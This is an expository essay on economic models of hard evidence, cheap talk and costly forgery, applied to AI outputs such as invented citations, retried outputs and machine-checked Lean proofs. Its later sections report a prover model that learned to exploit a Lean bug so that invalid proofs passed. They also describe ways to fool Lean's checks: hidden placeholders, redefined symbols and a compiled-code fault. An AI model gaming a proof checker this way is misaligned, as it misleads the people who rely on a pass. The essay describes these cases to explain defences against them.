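# Which AI outputs count as hard evidence: formal proofs, executable tests and fabricated citations

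## What economists mean by hard evidence

In economics, hard evidence is something a person can present only if certain facts hold. The term comes from the theory of strategic communication, which studies a sender who knows something and a receiver who does not know it but has to act, such as a seller and a buyer, a job applicant and an employer, or a lawyer and a judge. The sender wants a decision in her favour, and the receiver has to work out how far he can rely on what she presents.

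The same problem now arises with AI. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it can write prose, computer code and mathematical proofs on request. Its wrong outputs often look like right ones. To say which outputs count as evidence, and of what, we need a distinction that economists worked out in the early 1980s while studying salesmen and their customers.

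The opposite of hard evidence is cheap talk: a message that anyone can send freely, whatever the facts. *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2025), a survey of the theory of evidence, begins with older models in which cheap talk can be informative because different senders want different things. A patient who wants the right treatment has no reason to mislead the doctor about where it hurts, so the doctor learns something from what she says. But many senders want the same thing in every case. A lawyer wants a favorable ruling whether or not her client is in the right, and a seller wants the sale whether or not the product is any good. The listener learns nothing from their bare assertions, because they would make them either way. In such settings, Ben-Porath and colleagues write, nobody can credibly communicate information without evidence.

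### Types, messages and what a message proves

In the formal model, the sender has a type t, which represents what she privately knows, and T is the set of all possible types. The receiver knows how likely each type is but not which one he is facing. M(t) is the set of messages that a sender of type t can send. A message that every type can send is cheap talk, and a message that only some types can send is hard evidence.

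A message m proves to the receiver only that the sender was able to send it. Her type must therefore lie in the set of types t for which m is in M(t), which economists write as M⁻¹(m). The receiver may infer more from what he knows of the sender's motives, but the message alone does not establish those inferences.

The survey's example is a person who may or may not be able to play the piano. Type p can play and type n cannot. There are two possible messages, a classical sonata (c) and random banging on the keys (r). Type p can produce either, but type n can only bang, so M(p) = {c, r} and M(n) = {r}. Playing the sonata proves that the sender is type p. Banging proves nothing, since both types can do it. A pianist can therefore prove that she can play, but nobody can prove that she can't. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, gives a similar example with money. Someone with $20 can prove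 that she has at least $10 by laying $10 on the table, but she cannot prove that she has no more in her other pocket.

One can also describe evidence without messages, by listing the facts each type can prove. A fact is the set of types for which it holds. The pianist can prove {p}, or she can prove only the empty statement that her type is in T. The non-pianist can prove only the empty statement. This description is equivalent to the one with messages if the list meets two requirements. Evidence must be true, meaning that a type can prove a fact only if the fact holds for her. Evidence must also be consistent, meaning that every type it does not rule out must be able to present the same evidence. For example, playing the sonata proves that she is type p, not merely that she is "type p or type n", because type n cannot play it.

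The truth requirement is weak enough to hold even when documents can be forged, because whoever sends m is trivially among the people able to send m. In the survey's example, someone who produces a house deed in her own name proves that she either has been a house owner or has "acquired a forged document". In a town full of skilled forgers, this is still true but of little use to a buyer. What a message proves therefore depends on who is able to send it, which economists specify by assumption.

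Bull and Watson (2000), in *Evidence Disclosure and Verifiability*, give the example of a dispute over whether a debtor has paid. The debtor may hold a receipt and a cancelled cheque, which exist only if she paid, and she can bring a friend to testify that she paid whether or not she did. The creditor has a bank notice of a bounced cheque if she did not pay, and a colleague who will testify against her in any event. Bull and Watson call a document that a party can provide whatever the facts are a "cheap document", and they count the testimony of both witnesses as cheap. The cancelled cheque is not cheap in this sense because it would be prohibitively expensive to produce if she had not paid, since she "cannot convincingly forge a canceled check." That claim about forgery could be false, or could become false.

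### Why a sceptical receiver learns everything

Two 1981 papers showed that when evidence cannot be forged, a receiver can work out what the sender knows even if the sender has no goodwill. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller of closed boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box. He may print the exact number on the box, print "at least three", or print nothing, but he may not print a falsehood. A buyer who sees a blank box should conclude that it is empty, because a seller with any apples in the box could have said so and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

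In a smaller example, a sender is equally likely to be worth 1, 2 or 3 to the receiver. She holds a certificate of her value, which she can show or withhold. The receiver wants to estimate her value as accurately as possible, so he uses the average of the values he hasn't ruled out. The sender wants the estimate to be high, as a job applicant does when the estimate sets her wage.

If all three senders stay silent, the receiver values each of them at 2. The sender worth 3 therefore does better by showing her certificate, which brings her 3. Only the senders worth 1 and 2 would then stay silent, so the receiver's estimate for a silent sender drops to 1.5. The sender worth 2 now prefers to show her certificate too. Only the sender worth 1 stays silent, and the receiver values her at 1. Each sender gets exactly what she is worth and the receiver learns every sender's worth, even though the sender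 worth 1 would have preferred him to learn nothing and the sender worth 2 would have been indifferent.

Economists call this unravelling. It works for any finite number of types, starting from the top. The best type can prove herself, so she never ends up with less than her value. No lesser type can therefore share her message, and the same argument then applies to the next-best type. The receiver assumes that each message came from the worst type that could have sent it. Milgrom (1981) calls this attitude "extreme skepticism" in *Good News and Bad News*, where he proves the result for a salesman with data about his product. A sender facing such a receiver can do no better than to rule out every type below her own.

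The unravelling result has known limits. Suppose the receiver can only accept or reject a sender, and accepts anyone he expects to be worth more than 1.5. With no information he expects 2, so he accepts everybody. The sender worth 3 then gains nothing from showing her certificate, and universal silence is stable. Unravelling is also incomplete if some senders have no certificate or if showing one is expensive. In all these cases a sender may withhold information, but she still cannot present a certificate for a value she does not have.

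Economists have kept that restriction for four decades. In *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2017), the informed party has some pieces of verifiable evidence and chooses which to disclose. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) uses the simplest form of the assumption, in which a message is a set of possible states of the world and a sender can use it only if the set includes the true state.

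### When everyone can forge the certificate

Now change one thing in the example. Let every type produce a certificate for 3 that the receiver cannot tell from a real one.

The sender worth 1 used to get 1. She now presents a certificate for 3, and so does the sender worth 2. The receiver knows they can do this, so he can't rule out any type when he sees the certificate. His estimate stays at 2, the average of all three types, which makes the certificate cheap talk.

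The sender who really is worth 3 cannot avoid this by presenting something else. The other two can present anything she can, so neither has to accept a lower estimate than hers. A receiver who reasons correctly is right on average, so the three estimates average 2, and hers cannot exceed that. She loses at least 1 because others can forge certificates, even though her own is genuine. Grossman describes the same outcome for a market in which sellers can neither make verifiable claims nor offer warranties: the best and worst goods sell for the same price.

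A certificate's strength as evidence depends on how many senders can forge it. Suppose the sender worth 2 can forge the top certificate but the sender worth 1 cannot. The certificate then proves that the value is 2 or 3, and a receiver who sees it estimates 2.5.

| Who can present the certificate for 3 | What it proves | Estimate for type 1 | Estimate for type 2 | Estimate for type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
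| Type 3 only | The value is 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Types 2 and 3 | The value is 2 or 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All three types | Nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Forgery, in other words, enlarges the set of worlds in which an item can appear. In the middle row the certificate is still hard evidence, though of a weaker claim than the one printed on it. So it is not very informative to hear that an item "can be forged". One wants to know by whom, or rather in which circumstances, and what those circumstances have in common. (Forgery that costs something, or that succeeds only some of the time, calls for a richer model than this one.)

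The receiver in the table always knows what others can forge. If a receiver has not noticed the change and still takes the certificate for 3 at face value when all three types present it, he values everyone at 3 and overpays by 1 on average, because his list of who can send what is out of date.

### The question for an AI output

Economists who assumed that evidence could not be forged justified the assumption by pointing to arrangements outside their models. Grossman considers statements that a seller can guarantee because a third party can check them after the sale at negligible cost. A diamond merchant, for example, can promise in writing to take a stone back if it weighs less than he said. A doctor can guarantee a statement of his class standing, but not the claim "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody could settle what "best" means. Milgrom assumes that a salesman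 may conceal his data but "cannot misreport them", and suggests that product demonstrations or truth-in-advertising laws might ensure this. Bull and Watson appeal to cost. Whether an item is hard evidence therefore depends on how it can be checked and on what forgers are able to fake.

What an AI system can produce and what the receiver can check can both differ greatly from one kind of output to the next, so one has to ask of each kind separately in which states of the world an AI system could have produced the output and had it pass the receiver's check. The output proves that the actual state is one of these. If the claim is true in all of them, the output is hard evidence for it. If the claim is false in some of them, the output falls short of proof, and if they include every possible state, the output is cheap talk.

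The question has to specify the check because the same item can be worthless under one check and strong under another. For example, if a reader checks only that a reference to a journal article has plausible authors and a volume number, an invented reference passes as easily as a real one. If he finds the article in the journal's own archive, he has ruled out that it doesn't exist, but not that it exists and fails to support the point at issue. A proof assistant, a program that mechanically checks each step of a formal proof, is a far more exacting check, but we can still ask which possibilities it rules out.

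The weakest check in common use is probably the reader's sense that something looks convincing. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that this impression used to have some value as evidence in science because work that looked convincing tended to be sound, and that generative AI breaks this connection at almost no marginal cost. In one of its examples, researchers use brain activity to reconstruct the pictures a person was looking at. A diffusion model, the type of program behind many image generators, can produce a photorealistic picture even when the brain data contribute almost nothing. Because such a picture is available whether or not the method works, readers can't use its realism to tell which is the case.

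Whether anyone in such a laboratory meant to deceive makes no difference to the question above, because a message set lists what a sender is able to send, whatever her intentions. An heir who finds a forged deed in the attic and sincerely believes it is real can present it just as the man who paid for the forgery can. The survey's wording covers them both, since each has acquired a forged document. Similarly, a language model may cite a non-existent article because the likeliest next words happened to form a reference, or because a user told it to invent some. Either way, the model was able to send the reference even though the article does not exist. "Forgery" is a slightly unfair word for the first case, but the receiver sees the same text and has the same reason to doubt it.

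The sender's intent matters to the receiver because it affects how often a false item turns up and which way the errors lean, but it doesn't change the set of states in which one can turn up. In the three-type example, the estimate fell to 2 because the low types wanted to pass for high ones and took every chance to do so. An honest sender who errs now and then would produce fewer false certificates. The set is well defined even if the sender doesn't know her own type, though the unravelling argument requires that she does. One can therefore say what an AI system's output proves without first settling what, if anything, the system knew or wanted.

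Evidence that a system is honest therefore does not turn its assertions into hard evidence. It gives the receiver a reason to trust the source, which he needs because the output does not settle the matter by itself. Hard evidence, in turn, does not depend on the source's honesty, so even a notorious liar can prove that he plays the piano by playing a sonata.

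## Models of evidence that can be faked

A message set records only whether the sender can produce an item, but most real forgeries are either expensive or unreliable. A counterfeiter can make a passable banknote if he spends enough on paper and plates, and economists model this by assigning a cost to faking. A student who guesses every answer will sometimes pass a multiple-choice exam, so the examiner needs probability to work out how often someone who has learnt nothing will pass. Logic adds the question of whether any single object could settle the claim at all, which matters a good deal for proofs and computer code.

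### Faking at a price

Suppose a sender is worth either 1 or 3 with equal probability, and the receiver pays her what he expects her to be worth. A sender worth 3 has a certificate for free, while a sender worth 1 can buy a forged one for c.

If the receiver trusts certificates, he pays 3 for one and 1 for silence, so a forgery earns a low sender an extra 2. When the price of a forgery, c, is above 2, nobody buys one and the certificate counts as hard evidence. When c is below 1, every low sender buys one. The receiver expects this and pays only the average, 2, but a low sender still nets 2 − c, which is more than the 1 she would get by staying silent. When c is between 1 and 2, only some low senders forge. At c = 1.5, for example, one in three low senders forges, the receiver pays 2.5 for a certificate, and a forger nets 1, the same as she would get by staying silent.

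So the certificate loses its value gradually as c falls, and it has none left at c = 1, well before forgery is free. Its value depends on the cost of faking relative to the gain. If everything at stake grew tenfold, a forgery would have to cost 20 to keep everybody honest.

*Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification* (Lacker and Weinberg, 1989), an early treatment of the problem, studies two people sharing a risk. One has a fixed endowment and doesn't mind risk, while the other dislikes risk and has an endowment that varies, like a farmer's harvest. Both can see the harvest, but the farmer can falsify what they see, at a cost. A contract could smooth his income, but the more its terms depend on the visible harvest, the more he gains by tampering. For a broad class of falsification costs, the best contract that gives him no reason to tamper has the same terms for all harvests in a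 low range. Over a high range, its terms rise by less than one unit for each extra unit of harvest. The paper also finds that the best contract overall may involve some falsification, though none at the very highest harvests.

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, leaves out the contract and models only communication. The sender has a type between 0 and 1 and wants the receiver to think it is higher than it is. Every message has a literal meaning of the form "my type is x". A sender of type t who claims x bears a cost kC(x, t), where C depends on the size of the lie and k scales the cost of lying in general. In the basic case, telling the truth costs least, and each further bit of exaggeration costs more than the last. One can also read the message as data that the sender may doctor.

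In the equilibria Kartik studies, almost every sender exaggerates, but the receiver isn't systematically fooled because he knows how much each type of sender inflates her claim and discounts it accordingly. He would discount a truthful claim too, which would leave an honest sender worse off, so senders accept the penalty for lying even though their exaggeration deceives nobody.

This breaks down at the top of the scale. Imagine references that score candidates out of ten. A candidate worth 5 gets a 7, which employers read as 5. A candidate worth 8 already needs a 10, so no higher score is left for one worth 9. Low types therefore reveal themselves, while high types bunch together on the highest claim. Kartik proves that some bunching occurs for every k, provided that higher types never make lower claims and that the highest type's penalty is smallest when it tells the truth. As k grows, the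 bunching shrinks and communication approaches truth-telling.

*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies how to design a test when the person taking it can falsify its inputs. Its main example is emissions testing, where some carmakers installed "defeat devices", software that lowers a car's emissions only during a test. In the model, a car's true state s is positive if the car complies with the emissions standard and negative if it doesn't. The maker wants approval either way and can secretly make s look like another state t, at a cost that rises with the distance between them.

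The regulator can remedy this by setting the pass mark above the real standard. Suppose s is equally likely to be anywhere from −2 to 2, and shifting the reading by one unit costs as much as approval is worth. The regulator sets the pass mark at 1. A car at 0.3 complies but misses the mark, so its maker gains by paying 0.7 to shift the reading. A car at −0.3 would need a shift of 1.3, which costs more than approval is worth, so its maker doesn't attempt it. Every compliant car passes and no other car does, although many of the readings are false. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and show that the best tests have to induce it.

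Now suppose that shifting the reading by one unit costs only a quarter of what approval is worth. To keep out cars just below the standard of zero, the pass mark would have to be 4, but the scale ends at 2. The regulator does best by setting the mark at 2 and also approving some non-compliant cars, so that their makers have no reason to falsify. A maker just short of the standard could reach the mark by spending half of what approval is worth, so the regulator has to offer a one-in-two chance of approval to a maker who leaves the reading alone. If a one-unit shift costs a hundredth of what approval is worth, that chance rises to 98%, and the regulator approves nearly every car. When falsification is free, the result carries no information, and the regulator treats every car alike, based on prior beliefs.

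Kartik's model reaches a similar result. As k approaches zero, nearly all types make the highest claim available. The receiver then learns almost nothing if the sender always wants to look as good as possible. A sender whose interests partly match the receiver's can still convey some information, but only as she would through cheap talk.

An earlier model by Kartik and two colleagues is an exception. It puts no upper limit on types, so even a tiny disincentive to lie is enough for full revelation, because a good sender can always exaggerate a little more than the type below her is willing to. This is of little use where a check can only pass or fail, since good senders then have no room to exaggerate further.

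Kartik names several sources of lying costs: penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying the figures, and people's dislike of lying. A system that writes plausible text on request removes most of the work but leaves the audit in place, which suggests that deterring lies must depend more on detection as text becomes easier to generate. Similarly, in Perez-Richet and Skreta's model, if falsification costs nothing, a test can inform the receiver only if it also picks up signs of tampering, so that he can discount the result.

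### How often a false claim passes

In all of these models someone decides whether faking pays. A language model can produce a non-existent reference without anyone having made that calculation. The receiver can still ask how often a false claim would get past his check. Bayes' theorem tells him what to do with the answer:

odds after passing = odds before × Pr(pass | true) ÷ Pr(pass | false)

Pr(pass | true) is the probability that a true claim passes, and Pr(pass | false), the false-pass rate, is the probability that a false claim passes. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the receiver should multiply their odds that a claim is true after it passes.

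If true and false claims are equally common, and 95% of true claims pass a test but 1% of false ones do too, the likelihood ratio is 95. The odds that a claim that passes is true are then 95 to 1, a probability of about 99%. Hard evidence is one extreme of this scale, where no false claim can pass and a pass makes the receiver certain. At the other extreme is cheap talk, where the ratio is 1 and the receiver learns nothing because false claims pass as often as true ones.

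*Phantom Evidence* argues that the reliability of a pass depends almost entirely on the false-pass rate, the share of false claims that pass. Most true claims usually pass already, so raising their pass rate helps little. In the example, raising it from 95% to 100% lowers the share of passed claims that are false from one in 96 to one in 101, while cutting the false-pass rate from 1% to 0.1% instead lowers that share to one in 951.

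Readers tend to misjudge this rate because they compare a convincing output with all the outputs that might have appeared. In the paper's example, a reader may picture a million possible outputs and conclude that a lucky match has a one-in-a-million chance. If the system actually keeps returning to about 50 typical outputs, a lucky match happens one time in 50, and the reader has overestimated the evidence by a factor of 20,000. The paper calls this overestimate, measured on a logarithmic scale, phantom evidence.

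The remedy is often to change the check rather than improve the output. For the images reconstructed from brain activity, the paper supposes that 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, so realism has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06. If the check were instead to pick out the picture the person saw from 100 candidates, and genuine reconstructions succeeded 90% of the time and spurious ones 1% of the time, the ratio would be 90 for the same images.

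How likely a claim was to be true before the check still matters. If only one claim in a hundred is true beforehand, a claim that passes the check that gave 99% above has about a 49% chance of being true. *Phantom Evidence* points out that generative AI can also do harm by flooding a field with false claims, which lowers the share that are true.

#### Trying again until something passes

If the sender makes 50 attempts at each claim instead of one and shows only the best, a false claim passes at least once about 39.5% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and a true claim is almost certain to pass. The likelihood ratio falls from 95 to about 2.5, and the probability that the claim is true falls from about 99% to about 72%. With 69 attempts, a false claim is more likely than not to pass. However many attempts the sender makes, the receiver sees one successful output, which may not show how many failures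 came before it.

The 39.5% assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has a 1% chance of passing. Real attempts by one system may repeat the same mistake. In the extreme case where they all pass or all fail together, the chance that at least one of the 50 passes is still 1%. But a sender who learns from each rejection can raise the next attempt's chance above 1%, and then 39.5% may be too low.

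Correlation among successes weakens the receiver's evidence. If the same quirk lies behind many of a hundred convincing results from one system, they are worth fewer than a hundred independent results. *Phantom Evidence* gives a formula for a simple case in which every pair of results has the same correlation r: n results are worth n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With r = 0.1, a hundred results are worth about nine independent ones, and a thousand are worth about ten.

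#### Why polish adds no information

Presenting evidence more clearly doesn't make it stronger. For example, software can turn a blurred photograph of a car's number plate into crisp digits, but anyone who has the photograph could run the same software, so they can't learn more about the car from the digits than from the photograph.

Information theorists call the general result the data-processing inequality. Let T be whether the claim is true, D the data that someone recorded, E the exhibit that she made from D, and C the reader's judgement of E. If nothing about T enters after the recording, then

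I(T; D) ≥ I(T; E) ≥ I(T; C)

where I(X; Y) is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Good presentation can prevent a loss along the way, for example by making a pattern in the data visible. It can't take the reader past what the data contained. The same holds for a language model that grades the exhibit. If it sees nothing but the exhibit, its verdict adds nothing about T. If it has reference answers or some other outside source, information enters from the side and the grade can be worth having.

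*Phantom Evidence* acknowledges several limits to its argument. Its mathematics is ordinary Bayesian inference. True claims may not pass most of the time, because studies in psychology and neuroscience often have too little data to detect real effects, and a stricter check may reject more true claims along with the false ones. In such cases, the goal should be a high likelihood ratio, not simply a low false-pass rate. In some fields, nobody can build a control that differs only in lacking the target. The worked example comes from the authors' own research and was chosen from several candidates.

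In practice, the paper's most important concession is that there is no unique way to count repeated tries, which include the analyses a researcher ran and those they might have run. It therefore offers its formula to show where false confidence enters, not to calculate how much. The false-pass rate also depends on which false claims are being checked. A check that passes 1% of careless errors may pass a much larger share of errors that someone selected because they pass.

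Mathematics is an awkward case for this account. A theorem follows from its axioms whether or not anybody has proved it, so a proof adds no information to the axioms in the information-theoretic sense. Readers still learn from proofs because they can't work out every consequence of the axioms themselves. What they learn from a proof depends on the form of the claim.

### Claims that one object can settle

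A witness is a single finite object that we can inspect to settle that a claim is true. For example, 83 × 97 is a witness that 8,051 is not a prime number, because anyone can multiply it out. It makes no difference whether the person who wrote it down found the factors by skill, by luck or by asking a machine.

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses this idea to separate two kinds of claim. A one-witness claim, which logicians call Σ₁, has the form "some object passes this check", where a program can finish the check in a finite number of steps. "This statement has a proof" is a one-witness claim, and the proof is the witness. "This program has a fault" is another, and its witness is an input together with the number of steps after which the program goes wrong.

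"This program has no fault" is different, because it covers every input and every number of steps. Logicians call such claims about all cases Π₁. A program that behaves correctly on a thousand inputs may still fail on the next one. The difficulty is very general, since Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. If a program stops, its run is a witness that anyone can check, but if it never stops, there may be no finite evidence of that.

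A proof can settle a claim about all cases, even when there are infinitely many. Suppose a program's counter starts at 0, and the user can press one button to add 2 or another to subtract 4. No sequence of presses will ever make the counter show 7, because it starts at an even number, both operations keep it even, and 7 is odd.

Programmers call a property like evenness an invariant. To prove that a program lacks a fault, they show that the invariant holds at the start, that every step preserves it, and that it rules out the fault. Each part concerns a single state or step, and together they cover every possible run. "There is a proof that this program has no fault" is itself a one-witness claim, so a finite document can answer a question about infinitely many cases. But a faulty program has no such proof, and in any given mathematical theory some true claims about all cases have no proof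 either.

#### What a better proposer changes

One might hope that a good enough AI system could get round this. Kang and Kim consider a loop in which a proposer, such as a language model, suggests candidates and a checker tests them one at a time. The loop returns "yes" when a candidate passes and "no" if it runs out of tries.

A "yes" is always right, because the loop has found a witness. But Kang and Kim prove that if no program can correctly sort all problems into those that have an answer and those that don't, the loop returns "no" for infinitely many problems that do have one. This holds for any computable proposer and any computable rule that limits the number of tries.

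The loop must wrongly return "no" on infinitely many problems. If there were only finitely many such errors, we could list those problems in a table and have a program check the table before using the loop's answer. That program would sort every problem correctly, which by assumption no program can do.

A better proposer finds more witnesses in the same number of tries, which may be extremely valuable, but it doesn't make any witness more conclusive. A failed search still doesn't prove that no witness exists, because the next candidate might have been one.

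How much this matters for real programs is debatable. Real computers have limited memory, so in principle one could check every state a machine can reach, and Turing's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Kang and Kim reply that a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, far too many to check, so in practice the untested cases might as well be infinite. This seems right if the goal is certainty. But the theorem doesn't establish how often the loop is wrong about the problems people care about, and "infinitely many" errors may still be rare.

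A failed search counts for more on the probabilistic account. If a system finds a fault in 95% of faulty programs and never reports one that isn't there, then finding nothing gives a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, in favour of a sound program. That raises the probability that the program is sound from 50% to about 95%. A system that found only half of all faults would raise it to about 67%. A better system can therefore make a failed search much stronger evidence, though never a proof. Kang and Kim's notion of assurance doesn't capture this difference, because it considers only whether a claim has a derivation.

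A proof depends on things that it doesn't establish. The checker must accept only genuine proofs, which is itself a claim about all cases, and Lean, a widely used proof assistant, has had bugs that let it accept invalid ones. The underlying theory must be consistent, and the formal definitions must mean what people take them to mean. For software, the running machine must also behave like the mathematical model in the proof. Kang and Kim describe a proof of safety as moving the risk to these assumptions rather than removing it.

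### How cost, probability and logic fit together

Cost and probability are easier to use together than apart. If one attempt costs a cent and 1% of false attempts pass, a forger needs on average 100 attempts, so a forgery costs him about a dollar. When a pass is worth $1,000, that deters nobody. To make forging unprofitable, the false-pass rate would have to be below one in 100,000, and if the price of an attempt fell to a tenth of a cent, below one in a million. (This again assumes independent attempts, and no penalty for failed ones.)

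The cost models explain why forgery becomes more common when more is at stake or when faking gets easier, which a false-pass rate alone does not. But they explain little about unintentional errors, and they assume that the receiver knows how hard the evidence is to fake. A false-pass rate covers both careless and dishonest senders, but someone has to measure it, and a rate measured on last year's systems may be wrong for this year's.

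In both accounts, if the false-pass rate is above zero, a sender who can retry with little effort will eventually get a false claim past the receiver. A one-witness claim with a correct checker is the exception, because a false claim has no witness and so can't pass, however many times the sender tries. This reasoning doesn't establish that the checker is correct, or that the claim it checked is the one the receiver cares about.

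## Machine-checked proofs and attacks on their checkers

Formal proofs are the AI outputs that come closest to unforgeable evidence. But the programs that check them have contained bugs, and in 2026 researchers used AI systems to find some of these bugs. The best-documented case is the proof assistant Lean.

### From a script to a proof term

Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
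  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line gives the theorem a name, `swap`, and a statement: for any natural numbers a and b, a + b equals b + a. The second line proves it with `Nat.add_comm`, a fact already in Lean's library. (This is a bit like proving a theorem by looking it up, but it shows all the parts.)

Lean first translates the statement into its core language, which leaves nothing to context. It settles, for instance, that + here means addition of natural numbers and not of matrices. Then it runs the script. Most scripts consist of tactics, small programs that carry out a step of a proof or search for one. Whatever the tactics do along the way, they have to end up with a proof term, a single expression in the core language that contains the whole argument. The term for `swap` is short:

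```lean
fun a b => Nat.add_comm a b
```

It means "given any a and b, apply `Nat.add_comm` to them".

Finally, Lean passes the term to its kernel, the small part of the program that checks finished proofs. In Lean's logic, every expression has a type. A statement is a type, and a proof is an object of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by working out the term's type and comparing it with the statement. `Nat.add_comm` has the type "for all n and m, n + m = m + n". With a in place of n and b in place of m, this becomes a + b = b + a, which is the statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the script had given b before a, the term would have proved b + a = a + b, and Lean would have rejected it, even though that equation is also true. The kernel treats expressions such as 2 + 2 and 4 as the same, so it sometimes has to calculate too.

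*Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery needed to build and check expressions in Lean's logic. Everything else in Lean can be large and experimental. According to Lean's manual, a bug in a tactic doesn't threaten soundness, because the kernel rejects the faulty term that results.

The same reasoning applies to whoever wrote the script. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes a collaboration that determined, for each ordered pair of 4,694 algebraic laws, whether the first implies the second. Volunteers answered these 22,028,942 questions with a mixture of handwritten proofs and output from automated provers. Human moderators had reviewed contributions to earlier online collaborations in mathematics, but they could not have reviewed twenty million statements. Contributors instead had to submit their proofs in Lean, so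 nobody needed to know how good the mathematician or program that produced them was.

If the kernel works correctly and accepts `swap`, the statement follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms declared in the file and its imports. The reader still has to find out what those axioms are.

### Unfinished proofs that pass as finished

Lean lets a mathematician use a lemma before proving it by writing `sorry` in place of the missing proof. Lean warns about the theorem that contains `sorry`. But Lean's guide to validating proofs cautions that a later theorem that relies on the unfinished one still gets blue double ticks in the editor, the usual sign of a completed proof.

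The Lean command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes without proof, including assumptions inherited from other theorems. A missing proof appears as an axiom called `sorryAx`. For a complete proof, the list normally contains at most three axioms, all standard parts of Lean's logic. Roughly, they state that equivalent statements are equal, that one can pick an element from any nonempty collection, and that equivalent objects can be treated as a single object. Any other axiom on the list is an extra assumption, which might be false or might be the theorem itself. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* also recommends checking that Lean compiled the file containing the main theorem.

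Relying on a weaker check caused trouble with DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model for writing Lean proofs. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts more likely in future, and counted an attempt as successful if Lean accepted the proof. In Lean 4.9.0, a tactic that suggests possible next steps could, under certain conditions, leave a gap in a proof without declaring the usual placeholder. The invalid proof would still compile, and the developers reported in 2025 that their model had exploited this bug.

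The model need not have planned this. In *A better Lean checker*, a thread on the Lean users' forum, Rute (2025) explains that a model can find a bug by trying millions of things at random, and training then teaches it to repeat whatever worked. He adds that Lean users had commonly believed a theorem could skip the kernel only if somebody wrote special code to manipulate Lean, whereas this bug needed only an ordinary tactic inside a proof.

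Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much such proofs can inflate a model's score. They ran the smaller version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on 659 problems from PutnamBench, which is based on a university mathematics competition. They first applied the standard test, which counts a proof as successful if it compiles and its text doesn't contain the word `sorry`. Then they listed the axioms behind each successful proof and rejected any proof that depended on `sorryAx`.

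This removed 4 proofs with 32 attempts per problem and 8 with 128. When a search procedure used Lean's results to choose which approaches to pursue, the counts were 11 and 19. For scale, a different model in the same study, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, solved between 18 and 36 of the problems, depending on the method and the number of attempts. Vamshi and Yang decline to attribute the higher counts to the search procedure. Their audit does show that scanning a proof's text is a poor substitute for listing its axioms.

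### Calculations outside the kernel

Lean's kernel is slow at large calculations, so Lean lets a proof hand a calculation to compiled code and take the answer as given. A reader of such a proof has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, along with every hand-written replacement in the library. These replacements are faster versions of functions, which programmers have supplied and promised do the same thing as the originals.

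One such promise turned out to be false. The security company behind Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) was using GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, to try out a new method of code review when it came across a fault in the function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. For a piece starting at an astronomically large position, the function's logical definition gives an empty string, but the compiled version gave back the entire original. By calculating the same thing both ways, one could prove that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Trail of Bits used it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines, complete with blue ticks. (Anthropic's genuine formal proof of the theorem, which the article mentions for comparison, has 13 million lines.)

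The fault affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. A Lean developer proposed a partial fix about 90 minutes after the report, and the rest took five days. In the meantime, any reader who listed the bogus proof's axioms would have seen a fourth one, because Lean has recorded a separate axiom for each calculation that a proof takes from compiled code since version 4.29.0. This made the proof unusually easy to spot, but a reader who saw only the ticks would have had no warning.

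### Checking a proof from a stranger

Lean's guide distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which contain code designed to trick the user or exploit a bug. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This fits the principle that what an output proves depends on what its producer was able to send, whatever the producer intended.

A malicious Lean file is dangerous because Lean runs parts of it as code while building the proof. That code could alter other files on the computer, change the Lean installation, or add a theorem that the kernel hasn't checked. One defence is lean4checker, which runs every proof in the stored build through the kernel again. This catches a theorem that skipped the kernel the first time.

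lean4checker doesn't catch a theorem whose statement has changed its meaning. Rute gives an example in which a file redefines the plus sign for natural numbers to mean multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The build succeeds, lean4checker finds no errors and the list of axioms is clean, because the proof is valid under the new definition: 1 times 0 is 0. According to Rute, lean4checker wouldn't have been enough in the DeepSeek case either, because it doesn't check that the promised theorem is in the file.

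Rute proposed an official tool that would compare each submission with a reference statement, as two volunteers' prototypes already did. The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, has since built one for a series of AI mathematics competitions. As Lean's *Comparator* describes it, the person who wants the proof first writes the statement in a file of their own, called the challenge, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator then works as follows:

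1. It builds the submission in a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to stop a program from tampering with the rest of the computer.
2. It exports the result as plain data, so that only definitions, statements and proof terms remain and none of the submitter's code can run any more.
3. It checks that the submitted theorem has the same statement as the challenge, and that every definition used in the statement is the same too.
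4. It checks that the proof uses no axioms beyond a permitted list.
5. It runs everything through Lean's kernel again and, if the user asks for it, through Nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

The redefined plus sign fails at step 3, and a hidden placeholder or a result taken from compiled code fails at step 4. With Nanoda switched on, two kernels have to accept the theorem, so a bug in one isn't enough to let a false theorem through.

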